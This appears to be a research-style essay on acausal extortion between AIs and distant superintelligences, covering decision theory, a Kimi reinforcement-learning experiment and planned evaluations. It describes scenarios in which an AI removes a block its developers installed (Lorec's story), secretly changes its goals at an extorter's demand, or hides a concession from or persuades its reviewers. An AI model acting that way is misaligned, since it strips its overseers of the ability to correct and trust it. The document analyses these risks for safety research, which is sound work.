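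Soares illustrates the requirement with an attempted trade. Someone has a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. She reads as much of its code as she can follow and estimates a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain. She lets it out because a quarter of the universe on average is more than she expects from the next AI. But she would have made the same estimate for an AI that was going to cheat her. The AI's release therefore didn't depend on whether it would keep the bargain, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking it. The bargain works only if her decision depends on what this AI would actually do, which requires her to understand how it makes decisions.

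The dependence need not be strong. Soares points out that in Newcomb's problem it is better to take one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. For the same reason, a worried participant in a LessWrong discussion asked whether a rough idea of an extorter might be enough. Sceptics have to answer that a person's idea of a future superintelligence doesn't depend even slightly on whether it would really carry out the threat.

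The target must also know what the extorter wants. One sceptic imagines an AI on Earth called TOM and a distant superintelligence called EGBERT, which runs a trillion copies of TOM. The sceptic asks how TOM could know that EGBERT exists or what it wants TOM to do. Another commenter suggested that TOM could pick up hints. But the TOM on Earth can't receive hints from a mind it has no contact with. A copy could receive them, but it would then know that it was a copy, and its reasoning would no longer match the original's.

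The basilisk's demand is easier to guess, since a future AI would presumably want people to have built it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post from April 2026 that forum readers voted down, relies on this. It considers any future AI that wants to exist, rather than Roko's benevolent one. Such an AI might arise on the same planet within decades and could learn about its targets from the records they left, which makes it less arbitrary than EGBERT. However, Yudkowsky's argument concerns what the targets know about the AI, and they could not have studied an AI that did not yet exist.

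This argument therefore applies to people and to any AI that can imagine distant minds only in outline, but not to a superintelligence that can prove facts about how another one decides.

### Why carry out a threat if a bluff would do?

Yudkowsky's other main point in 2014 was that an extorter would much prefer to have its target believe the threat without having to carry it out. The earlier calculations compared making a real threat with making none, but the extorter can also bluff and lose nothing if the target refuses.

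Let p₁ be the probability that a target concedes to a bluff and p₂ the probability that it concedes to a real commitment. As before, G is the extorter's gain from a concession and C its cost of carrying out the threat. A bluff is worth p₁G on average and a real commitment is worth p₂G − (1 − p₂)C, so the commitment is better only if

p₂ − p₁ > (1 − p₁) × C/(C + G).

Committing to a threat is worthwhile only if more than C/(C + G) of the targets who would have defied a bluff would give in to the real threat. For Alice, that fraction is one third. If 40% of her targets would give in to a bluff, she should commit herself only if more than 60% would give in to a real threat. If her targets can't tell the difference, they are equally likely to give in to either, so committing herself gains her nothing and loses her money whenever someone refuses.

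This argument is weaker when the extorter can inflict harm using almost no resources. If C is a millionth of G, the commitment is worthwhile as long as about one in a million of those who would defy a bluff can tell that it is real. According to a participant in the same LessWrong discussion, someone once raised this objection with Soares, asking whether a superintelligence could really put the chance that punishing a person had a point below one in 10²⁴. Soares replied, "Flatly: yes." His confidence makes sense if nothing in a person's thinking responds to the extorter's actual policy, because p₁ and p₂ are then exactly equal and even a punishment that uses very few resources is wasted.

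The April 2026 post suggests that an extorter could also save resources by carrying out its threat in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible worlds. But the harm the target should expect would fall in the same proportion as the resources spent. And if the target can't detect a commitment to carry out the threat in every world, it can't detect a commitment to do so in only some of them.

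The post also treats the number of people who find the basilisk disturbing as evidence that the threat works. But their distress doesn't benefit an extorter unless it changes what they do. Someone who can't check whether a threat is real would be just as disturbed by a bluff, so their distress gives the extorter no reason to carry out the threat.

Soares describes an AI that could hide a feature in its code that only a superintelligence could detect, cooperating with minds that detect it and betraying those that don't. An extorter could likewise choose to carry out its threats only against minds able to confirm that it would. A mind would then put itself in danger by getting better at modelling extorters. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Roko in 2010.

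The argument applies to people and limited AIs, but it weakens as the target becomes better at telling commitments from bluffs. It also shows only that nobody would carry out the threat, so a limited AI might still give in.

### Do rival extorters cancel out?

A target that can imagine one extorter can usually imagine another with the opposite demand. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* discusses a reply by the LessWrong user interstice, who argues that many possible AIs would compete for influence over the people who might build them. If one AI would punish people for not helping to create it, a rival could punish them for helping, so nobody could know which one to obey.

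The argument doesn't need the two threats to be equally likely. Suppose conceding to one extorter lowers the chance of harm by q₁ and raises the chance of equal harm from a rival by q₂. If the harm is H and conceding costs D, conceding is worthwhile only if

(q₁ − q₂)H > D.

An AI with Bob's stakes would concede only if q₁ exceeded q₂ by more than ten percentage points. If q₁ is 13%, the AI would concede if there were no rival, but a rival with a q₂ of 4% is enough to make it refuse.

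Cancellation is a good reply to moderate threats but a poor one to enormous ones. If the threatened harm is a hundred million times as bad as conceding, the threats fail to cancel whenever the two probabilities differ by more than one in a hundred million. There is no reason to expect so close a match between extorters about which the target knows next to nothing.

The 2026 post objects that rivals clever enough to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate. Almost all of them want to exist, so they might agree on a common demand. In the discussion that led to the post, a commenter answered that making one AI more likely makes others less likely, so the possible AIs don't want the same thing. The commenter also thought AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group. Suppose developers have a 20% chance of giving an AI human values, and the remaining 80% is split evenly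 among 100 unrelated goals. Human values would then be 25 times as likely as any other goal, and AIs with those values would have reason to oppose threats against people.

This dispute resembles an old one about Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply that a god might just as well punish believers. The academic article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* makes the comparison and treats such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion. The 2026 post argues that the cases differ because people have good reason to expect that someone will build a superintelligence.

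That reply doesn't work against a distant extorter, because the target doesn't know the extorter's origins. One commenter imagines 10¹⁰⁰ possible minds on each side and concludes that any particular pair is too unlikely to be worth considering. This calculation gives every possible mind the same weight, though some kinds are surely more common than others. People and limited AIs can't find out which kinds these are, so the argument is reasonably strong for them. A superintelligence might be able to estimate which demands were most common, and then it could no longer assume that the demands cancel out.

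### What a causal reasoner would make of it

If both sides follow causal decision theory (CDT), neither seems to have a causal reason to respond to the other unless the target may be a copy. But a CDT agent may have reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent, which could bring the problem back.

The LessWrong user tailcalled, whose argument the 2026 post also discusses, thinks this change would be limited. If an AI that follows CDT were created in 2040 and considered becoming an agent that carries out acausal threats, the change could influence anyone who examined its code afterwards. It could not influence people who decided in 2030 whether to help build the AI, so the AI would have no reason to include them in the policy. For the same reason, it would not include distant AIs that its new code could never affect. So an AI that started with CDT would not become a basilisk or a distant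 extorter, however intelligent it was.

The post replies that an AI might have adopted timeless decision theory by the time it became superintelligent. It might also want minds like itself to exist in as many worlds as possible, and see acausal extortion as a means to this. But a CDT agent can understand timeless decision theory without adopting it. Wanting to exist in more worlds also gives the AI a reason to punish people only if it already thinks its choices matter in worlds it can't causally affect, which a CDT agent denies.

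Unlike the arguments about knowledge, this one depends on how an agent makes decisions, not on how intelligent it is. It applies to a superintelligence that began with CDT and changed itself only for causal reasons. Evolved minds and trained AIs may not have begun that way, and whether training produces acausal reasoners is an empirical question. One commenter's best guess is that the logical correlation between people is minimal. If so, people would act much the same under theories like FDT as under CDT, even when dealing with each other.

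### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems relevant to acausal trade, thinks that stories about a single threatening mind miss how acausal relations would mostly work. Raemon quotes his argument at length. In the usual story, two civilizations reach an agreement through nested simulations of each other. Critch argues that it would be far more efficient for them to write out arguments or proofs about each other, since a proof can refer to itself without going on forever.

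One of his tools is Payor's lemma, a result in the logic of provability. Let □x mean "x is provable". The lemma establishes that if □(□x → x) provably implies x, then x is itself provable. The proof takes six steps:

1. x → (□x → x). This holds for any statement x.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from step 1, because a proof of x can be extended to a proof of anything that x provably implies.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
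4. □x → x. This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Step 4 is now a theorem, so it is provable.
6. x. This follows from steps 3 and 5.

Suppose x is the statement that every civilization in some group follows a certain norm. Each civilization resolves to follow the norm if it can prove that provable agreement on the norm would lead to actual agreement. If all the civilizations know about these resolutions, the resolutions supply step 3, and the group arrives at the norm without running any simulations.

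The lemma doesn't depend on what the norm is. The proof would work equally well if x were "the extorter makes its demand and the target concedes", provided the target had resolved to concede on those terms. Nothing in the proof binds a target that has made no such resolution. Critch's conclusion therefore depends on a further claim about which norms civilizations would want to adopt.

He expects them to look for norms that many others would also accept, because pleasing the whole acausal economy is more efficient than bargaining with one partner at a time. They could also refuse certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes. He thinks the most likely norms are about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means not crossing it without the consent of whoever is on the other side. He suggests, for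 example, that distant civilizations should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas. The paperclip maximizer in Arbital's example breaks this norm when it makes an AI secretly change its goals, so other civilizations might refuse to deal with it.

Critch's use of proofs is in some tension with the argument about human limits. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before simulating an AI that might attempt blackmail. If short proofs can replace simulations, smaller minds may be able to deal acausally sooner than Raemon's threshold suggests. They would still need something to prove theorems about, and nobody has the code of a distant superintelligence.

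Other forum users doubt that acausal relations have the orderly structure Critch describes. One suspects that an agent would need a perfectly accurate simulation to trade with arbitrary partners, in which case it could not rely on general norms instead. The same user thinks that boundaries on Earth survive because people who violate them usually suffer for it, and that this protection will weaken once AIs can do every human job. Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey acausal norms automatically, noting that people often break norms that almost everyone accepts.

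Norms would deter an extorter only if it lost more by breaking them than it gained from extortion. The 2026 post considers superintelligences that care about evolved life and would attack an AI for tormenting people. If an extorter expects to lose a millionth of its resources to such attacks, its threats have to bring in at least that much. The post calls this very plausible but gives no estimate. Agents that can never meet can't attack one another, so a distant extorter would risk losing only the benefits of acausal trade, which could be anything from no loss to a serious one, depending on how much it trades.

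Acausal normalcy is mainly an argument about superintelligences, which are the most likely members of an acausal society. People and limited AIs would benefit from the society's norms only if more powerful agents extended those norms to them.

### How much would extorters take?

Some forum users expect extortion to be possible but rare. In an exchange about how bad it would be for misaligned AIs to control the future, one commenter thought extorters were unlikely to get more than 5% of all usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them. The commenter put the gains from further trade at perhaps 10% of the value of our universe, and was "wildly uncertain" about both figures.

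The commenter is optimistic partly because carrying out threats wastes resources, and partly because they see a simple way to avoid commitment races. An agent could resolve that once it understands how it should have made commitments, it will act as if it had made them that way all along. This resembles open-minded updatelessness and has a similar weakness, since an extorter may be able to exploit the agent's willingness to revise its policy. The commenter thinks the approach would probably work in practice but doesn't think this is obvious.

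Even if the 5% figure is right, it could mean that every AI loses a twentieth of its resources or that one AI in twenty loses everything. The estimate covers a whole population of superintelligences, so it offers little reassurance to the principals of any particular AI.

A share of resources is also a poor measure of harm. The same commenter guesses that the worst use of a given amount of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. In that case, extorters who spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats would cancel the good done by the best use of another 5%. At a ratio of 100 to one, 0.05% would be enough. People who think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness would choose a higher ratio, and the other participant in the exchange gives some weight to this view.

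### When the target is not human

A commenter on Raemon's essay agrees that extortion between AIs and humans probably doesn't work, but worries about what will happen after people develop advanced AI, when the limits of human minds will no longer be a reason for confidence. The commenter worries about aligned AIs as well as misaligned ones, and doubts that people will soon solve the philosophical problems involved without help from a superintelligence.

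This reply is correct about the two arguments that Yudkowsky emphasized in 2014. He allowed that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other might cooperate with confidence. The same knowledge would let a target confirm that an extorter was not bluffing. He asked why anyone would make the effort to give a blackmailer a reason to act, and the same question applies to an AI. But an AI might acquire the knowledge for other reasons, such as looking for trading partners. It would then lack the ignorance that protects people and would have to rely on a policy of refusal instead.

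Limited AIs may be able to reason about distant minds well enough to be swayed by a threat, but not well enough to tell whether the threat is real. Extorters would have little reason to punish them, and the danger would come from the AIs' own mistakes. Some people have worried about Roko's basilisk for months without being able to model it, so a mind can take such a threat seriously before it has good reason to.

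Misaligned AIs might also extort others. The participant who was less optimistic about commitment races feared that these AIs would compete with aligned AIs to influence vulnerable AIs elsewhere. On this view, a misaligned AI could do harm well beyond the region it controls. The more optimistic participant called the concern reasonable but thought competition over extortion would matter less than gains from trade.

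Norms among superintelligences might be the best remaining protection, but they might not cover everyone. The 2026 post argues that such norms might apply only to minds that can take part in acausal dealings. Humans can't, so a superintelligence could respect its equals and still extort people. In the earlier discussion, the post's author compared this to people killing microbes with soap and seeing nothing wrong with it. Another forum user argues that weaker agents have more to gain from cooperation, and that an agent that knew nobody could match it would have little reason to cooperate.

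However, a powerful mind can't easily know that nothing stronger exists. If it accepts a rule that the strong may mistreat the weak, it has to consider that something stronger might apply that rule to it. The post mentions this reply but doesn't present it as decisive, since a superintelligence might be justified in thinking it was above every boundary that mattered.

Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships. The child is safe largely because some of the adults care about it. An aligned superintelligence could protect its principals in the same way, since it could deal with the others as an equal and would treat a threat against its principals as a threat against itself. An early, limited AI could not do this because it would be vulnerable too, and its principals might overestimate its ability to protect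 them.

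## Do present AI systems reason in ways that would expose them?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI would give in to an extorter it has had no contact with. Researchers have studied related questions, such as which decision theories training tends to produce, how language models answer Newcomb-like puzzles, and how they play games against copies of themselves. The experiments described earlier on threats to burn money involved extortion, but the models received those threats as messages.

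The related work is still relevant. An AI that chose its actions purely by their causal effects and was sure it was not a copy would ignore a distant extorter, but an AI that reasoned in some other way might not.

### Does success favour acausal reasoning?

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that nothing clearly selects for acausal decision theories. Some people expect capable AIs to end up with a theory like FDT because they think agents that follow such theories do better. But a CDT agent can also commit in advance to resisting exploitation or taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and it can cooperate with an AI whose code it can read. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to one-boxing, but he doesn't accept that intelligent reasoning must lead to it, since he knows of no measure of success that favours one-boxing without assuming that it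 is right.

A commenter asked whether a CDT agent that commits to acting like an FDT agent proves the opposite. DiGiovanni, much like tailcalled, answered that the commitment need only cover cases where it causally influences what others predict, which excludes a distant extorter. Competition could therefore produce AIs that resist the blackmailers they meet but have no interest in agents they will never meet.

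DiGiovanni also doubts that everyday life contains many Newcomb-like problems. Soares argues that it does, because people leak information about how they make decisions. An untrustworthy person's face may give her away, so whether others trust her is correlated with whether she cheats them. DiGiovanni answers with the "tickle defence", which holds that the correlation disappears once she accounts for what she already knows about herself. Suppose people trust 90% of those who are honest by character and 30% of those who are not. Learning that a stranger had cheated would lower your estimate of the chance that others had trusted her. But someone who knows she is dishonest puts her own chance of being trusted at 30%, whether or not she cheats this time.

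Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, calling such dynamics commonplace wherever AI systems deal with people or other AIs. In their example, if a single self-driving car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days those were, and caution would prevent accidents while adding little time. But once a whole fleet is known to be cautious, other drivers cut its cars off, and the journeys get longer.

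The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Drivers learn about the fleet by reading about it or encountering it, so its maker can influence them causally by choosing a different policy. Bell and colleagues study how a learning algorithm misses this effect when it rates one manoeuvre at a time. Their example does not show that agents do better by caring about minds they cannot causally influence.

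Some evidence also points to selection in the other direction. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, sets FDT agents against CDT and EDT agents in a simulation of evolution and argues that FDT's advantages extend to more ordinary games. The result depends on which problems the agents face and whether they can commit beforehand, which is what DiGiovanni disputes.

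### What learning from rewards produces

Bell and colleagues analyse value-based reinforcement learners, which use the rewards they receive to estimate how much each action yields and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the learner takes only the opaque box and fills that box with the same probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

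| How often the learner takes one box | Average reward for taking one box | Average reward for taking both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever the learner's current habits, so the learner shifts towards taking both and its reward falls from 10 to 5. Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the action it rates highest, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one in which every action is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes.

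A learner sometimes finds the best policy and sometimes never settles on one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts how likely you are to be in each of two cities and chooses his own city with the same probabilities. Picking a city at random is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In simulations of a slightly altered version, one common type of learner reliably found the best mixture as long as it reduced its experimentation slowly enough. Another type can't settle on an even mixture because it always favours one action.

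Training of this kind would leave an AI open to ordinary blackmail but teach it to ignore acausal extortion. Suppose such a learner keeps receiving letters with the stakes of mechanical blackmail. Once a letter has come, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it learns to pay, even if a policy of refusal would have stopped the letters. If it experimented with concessions to an extorter it never heard from, it would lose something each time and see no benefit, so it would learn to stop.

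The conclusion depends on what gets scored during training and on who scores it. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies instead of single actions, and these learners end up with the policy that EDT recommends. Oesterheld (2019) shows that an agent trying to maximize a score from an overseer is guided by both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to judge its actions. If the overseer used evidential reasoning and gave one-boxing a high score, even an agent that reasoned causally about its score would take one box.

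### A language model trained against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports the most direct evidence about language models. In its experiment, Kimi K2.6 was given 32 short scenarios in which it faced another instance of itself reading the same text. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

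The model answered each scenario 16 times per training step, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. If 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperating answer is scored against 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07. Each defecting answer is scored against 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. Training strengthens answers that beat the group's average, so it favours defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. Bell and colleagues' theory predicts the same shift towards defection for value-based learners, although Kimi's training used a different kind of algorithm.

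After 70 steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when the researchers asked it about decision theory in the abstract. They also tested it on 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a set of Newcomb-like questions that Oesterheld and co-authors published in 2024. On 24 of them, the model moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it moved the other way. The net shift of 22 questions is about a third of the number on which it had agreed only with EDT before.

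So training in a narrow set of games changed what the model said about philosophy, but it is less clear that the model had learned to reason causally. One commenter on the post, who favours theories like FDT, thinks those theories should probably recommend defection in this setting too. The commenter suggests the model may have moved towards CDT because CDT offers the most straightforward argument for defecting, and because texts associate CDT with defection in prisoner's dilemmas.

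The researchers don't expect developers to train commercial models on games that mirror this one. Other multi-agent training might push models towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, but there could be far more of it. Developers could perhaps override the effect with further training. Manifund's *Acausal safety*, a proposal for funding work on acausal interactions, warns that AI companies might train their systems towards CDT without noticing, because they think little about decision theory.

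Such a push could have lasting effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites work by Cooper and others for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so later AIs may inherit the leanings of earlier AIs or of their developers. The CDT agent in retro blackmail, for example, turned down a modification that would have made it richer.

### What models say and what they do

Before its extra training, Kimi mostly favoured theories like FDT when it didn't favour CDT. The same researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. At least some of the leading models of 2026 thus endorse a theory under which acausal threats are conceivable. But FDT's defenders recommend refusing blackmail, so we can't tell from this preference whether the models would give in.

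A model's stated views can also change with the wording of a question. After training, Kimi called it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma 18 times out of 20, compared with none before. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it persuaded itself that cooperation is rational, a common view on LessWrong.

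Even a model's choice in a game may reflect its guess about the purpose of the question. In one early answer to the stallholder scenario, Kimi first concluded that slashing the price was better whatever the other stall did. It then reversed that conclusion, partly on the grounds that such puzzles are usually designed to get a model to cooperate with its copy. If a model cooperates because it has guessed the expected answer, its choice is poor evidence of what it would do with its principals' money.

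*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is a more systematic study of how models behave in games. Models often seem to cooperate more with copies of themselves. Controlled experiments traced this to the models' belief that the other player's choices were correlated with their own, and models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. This is the closest of these findings to acausal extortion, because a threat without contact also depends on the target seeing a link between its own choice and a stranger's. However, the experiments tested cooperation and did not involve threats.

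The same research found large differences between families of models, and some families responded in opposite ways to an identical instruction to be rational. A simple method that used only 5 to 10 sample scenarios accounted for about half the variation in how a model behaved in new scenarios. An extorter with access to a model could therefore predict some of its behaviour from a few samples. A distant extorter has no samples and would have to infer the model's behaviour from general principles.

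Models may also assume that another agent's decision is linked to their own when it isn't. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, examines how agents predict one another when they can't communicate and their interests partly conflict. In a comment on related work, Chan notes that some recent models think about "superrationality", the idea that agents who reason alike will reach the same decision. This seems to help them cooperate with exact copies, but it can backfire with a different model. Under the payoffs in the Kimi experiment, a model that cooperates because it wrongly expects the same in return loses 1 point while the other gains 2. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

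For extortion, the corresponding mistake would be to believe that a distant agent's threat depends on one's own choice when it doesn't. An AI could make this mistake even if no extorter exists. According to the Manifund proposal, AIs will probably stay worse at decision theory than at skills such as persuasion and prediction, and acausal interactions might begin while they are still bad at it.

### Tests for bargaining mistakes

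The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for a related weakness, which is making commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Some tests will cover behaviour, such as whether a model endorses a rash commitment, including when a user asks for one, or fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. Others will cover reasoning failures, such as misunderstanding what an SPI is, drawing faulty conclusions about other parties' incentives, or treating a question as settled when experts still disagree about it. Another failure would be making a high-stakes decision without first looking for SPIs, despite having the time and tools to do so.

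The Center plans to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to richer simulated environments. It will count only unambiguous mistakes, partly to avoid discouraging commitments that an SPI needs. It expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much can be learned about later models from current ones.

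By summer 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make such commitments. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the workflow, the next steps and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad. In April, the Center had said, on anecdotal evidence, that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs even with substantial background material, but it expected the set of tasks they could help with to grow, perhaps quickly. The tests concern AIs that can verify each other's commitments, so a model could pass all of them and still concede to an extorter it had only imagined.

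### What a direct test would have to measure

A direct test would give an AI a real task, a budget it could misspend and a way to consult its principals. The task material would let the AI infer that a distant agent might exist and want something, but would contain no message from that agent. Researchers would need to record what the AI thought and did during the task, because asking it afterwards what it would have done would not be enough. They would note whether it thought of the threat unprompted, how likely it considered each step in the argument, whether it gave in, and whether it told anyone.

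How often a system concedes in a single scenario would be hard to interpret, so the researchers would also need to vary the scenario one feature at a time.

| Change to the scenario | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The extorter sends a message | Whether the AI treats threats with and without contact differently |
| The extorter cannot predict the AI | Whether the AI concedes only when the threat could depend on its choice |
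| A rival extorter makes the opposite demand | Whether the AI considers threats it wasn't led to imagine |
| The AI has reason to think it is a simulation | Whether doubts about being a copy make it concede |
| The threatened harm is 1,000 times greater | Whether a large enough threat can outweigh any improbability |

The second comparison is the most important. If an AI conceded just as often to an extorter that couldn't predict its behavior as to one that could, it would be conceding by mistake, and better reasoning might fix this. If it conceded only when the extorter could predict it accurately, its decision theory would be the cause.

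Detecting rare failures would take many trials. If an AI conceded once in 1,000 runs, 300 runs would probably show no concessions, and it would take about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A low rate could still matter if many copies of the AI were at work, or if one concession meant that the AI secretly changed its goals.

Researchers can't include a real distant extorter, but a second AI could play the part. It would know how the target had behaved in other decisions but have no way to contact it. Before the target acted, the second AI would choose whether to commit to a punishment that would also leave itself worse off. With Alice's payoffs, its threats would be profitable only if the target conceded more than a third of the time. This would test how the target responds and whether an extorter can predict a target well enough to profit from its commitment. The extorter would know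 far more about its target than a mind in another part of the universe could, so a failure to profit would be stronger evidence against distant extortion than a success would be for it.

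## Should developers keep an AI from reasoning about distant agents?

An AI that never thinks about distant agents cannot concede to one, even if it would reason badly about threats. For this reason, Yudkowsky recommended on Arbital designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He made an exception for what he calls a Sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement on a large scale. He knew of no task for which a more limited AI would need to think about distant superintelligences, so the restriction would seem to reduce its usefulness little.

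Keeping an AI from reasoning about distant agents would also prevent harms that a policy of refusing threats would not. An AI that refuses every threat might still come to believe that a distant superintelligence is its real programmer, or simulate a hostile mind that then escapes. Yudkowsky was also worried about "mindcrime". An AI that modelled an alien civilization in enough detail might create conscious beings inside the model and harm them.

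*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives another reason why it might be good to keep early AIs away from such topics: they could learn too much too soon. An agent that follows evidential decision theory can influence only what it hasn't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce its power.

### What an exclusion has to achieve

Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes a limitation that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or restricts it to crude models that predict that part less well than it otherwise could. If the exclusion is reflectively stable, the AI also doesn't want to model that part, so it would keep the exclusion when modifying itself. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build a stable exclusion.

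Developers would first have to remove the AI's incentive to think about distant superintelligences. Almost any goal creates this incentive, since the AI might gain from acausal trade or from knowing whether it is in a simulation. If developers only blocked the thoughts, a capable AI would still have a reason to look for ways to have them.

Developers would also have to exclude a question that comes up in ordinary science. An AI that studies astronomy will come across the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when the universe seems to have so many places where they could arise. One possible answer is that advanced civilizations exist but are far away or hidden. An AI that takes this answer seriously may then consider what those civilizations want.

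The exclusion is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could predict everything else in the world well without knowing what is in your basement. It might build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job. It would be just as hard to keep a good mathematician from learning whether 333 is prime. Its digits add up to 9, which shows that it is divisible by 9, and multiplying 3 by 111 also reveals a factor.

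He thought a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice. For example, an AI could estimate how common alien civilizations are without modelling what any of them would decide, and it would then be unable to work out an extortionist's demand. It could still study most explanations of the Fermi paradox, but not the idea that aliens are hiding for strategic reasons.

### Removing knowledge from language models

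The closest practical work concerns dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines whether filtering documents related to biological threats out of a language model's training data durably keeps that knowledge out of the model. Filtering is more reliable than trying to remove the knowledge later, because further training can quickly undo the removal. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further with medical knowledge by both filtering the data and repeatedly training the model to get worse at predicting medical text. To make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

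These methods make it harder for someone else to teach a model what it lacks, but an AI that could be extorted might work out the missing idea by itself, starting from the Fermi paradox and some game theory. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. It also notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good data. An astronomy textbook with two pages on alien civilizations is an example.

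Filtering also doesn't control what a model reads later. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that added context can supply information missing from the training data, so an AI with web access could read about acausal extortion. The paper also warns that a censor could use the same filtering methods to suppress facts or viewpoints.

### Would the AI remove the block?

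In September 2024 the LessWrong user Lorec argued in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* that an AI might remove an exclusion out of loyalty to its creators. Lorec imagines a superintelligence with one limited task, such as Yudkowsky's example of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the level of their cells. The AI has good values, and its developers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The story then goes as follows:

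1. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure whose delayed replies suggest that he may be outside the Earth.
2. It realizes that it can't take its own creators' identity for granted either. It isn't human, so it has to check that they are what they seem.
3. While checking, it notices that something stops it from thinking about distant superintelligences in relation to its values.
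4. Its creators may have installed this block to protect it. But a distant superintelligence posing as its creators might have installed the block to avoid discovery.
5. The AI wants to serve its real creators, so it removes the block to find out.

After that, the AI has only whatever protection its values provide. Lorec would prefer to align the AI's "logical immune system" (its own way of handling such attacks), but admits to having no idea how. The title therefore compares the difficulty of two things nobody knows how to do. Lorec also acknowledges obvious objections to generalizing from one story.

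Step 4 has a gap. An AI can't suspect a distant superintelligence of installing the block unless it is already thinking about distant superintelligences, so the block must have partly failed. And if the block were reflectively stable, the AI would not want to remove it. Lorec's argument therefore applies to a block that partly fails, on an AI that still has an incentive to think about the subject. Developers may not be able to do better than that. The AI's suspicion also makes sense only if the superintelligence is impersonating the programmers. An extorter needs the AI to think about the extorter, so it would have no reason to install the block.

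In the comments, even the sceptic who asked how TOM could know what EGBERT wanted accepted that if simulated copies of an AI really outnumber the original, the AI should take this into account. Developers could then only try to give the AI evidence that they made it, which would be of limited use because an exact copy would see the same evidence. Lorec replied that many intelligent people find arguments that we live in a simulation at least somewhat convincing, so a superintelligence probably would too.

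### Where three designs stop the harm

An AI's need for an exclusion depends on what its developers let it do. The table compares an AI confined to tasks, one that must get human approval before large or irreversible steps, and one that acts on its own judgement.

| Design | Where it can stop extortion | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to tasks | Before the AI considers an extorter or infers a demand | A task leads the AI to the subject anyway | The AI can't help with some research |
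| Needs approval | After the AI decides to concede but before it acts | The AI hides the step or persuades the reviewers | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Acts on its own judgement | When the AI decides, or earlier if its policy deters extorters | The AI makes a mistake that nobody can correct | Developers must settle how it bargains before they release it |

Confinement works best for tasks like the strawberries, where the AI gains little from thinking about the rest of the universe, and less well for general scientific research. A confined AI also couldn't help researchers study acausal bargaining, and might fail to preserve bargaining options such as safe Pareto improvements for its successors. As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky hoped developers could install alarms that go off when an AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences planning to hack it.

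Requiring reviewers' approval would stop an open concession, such as a request to spend a hundredth of the budget on paperclips. In Arbital's blackmail scenario, though, the extorter demands that the AI secretly change its goals. Approval helps there only if reviewers would notice the change.

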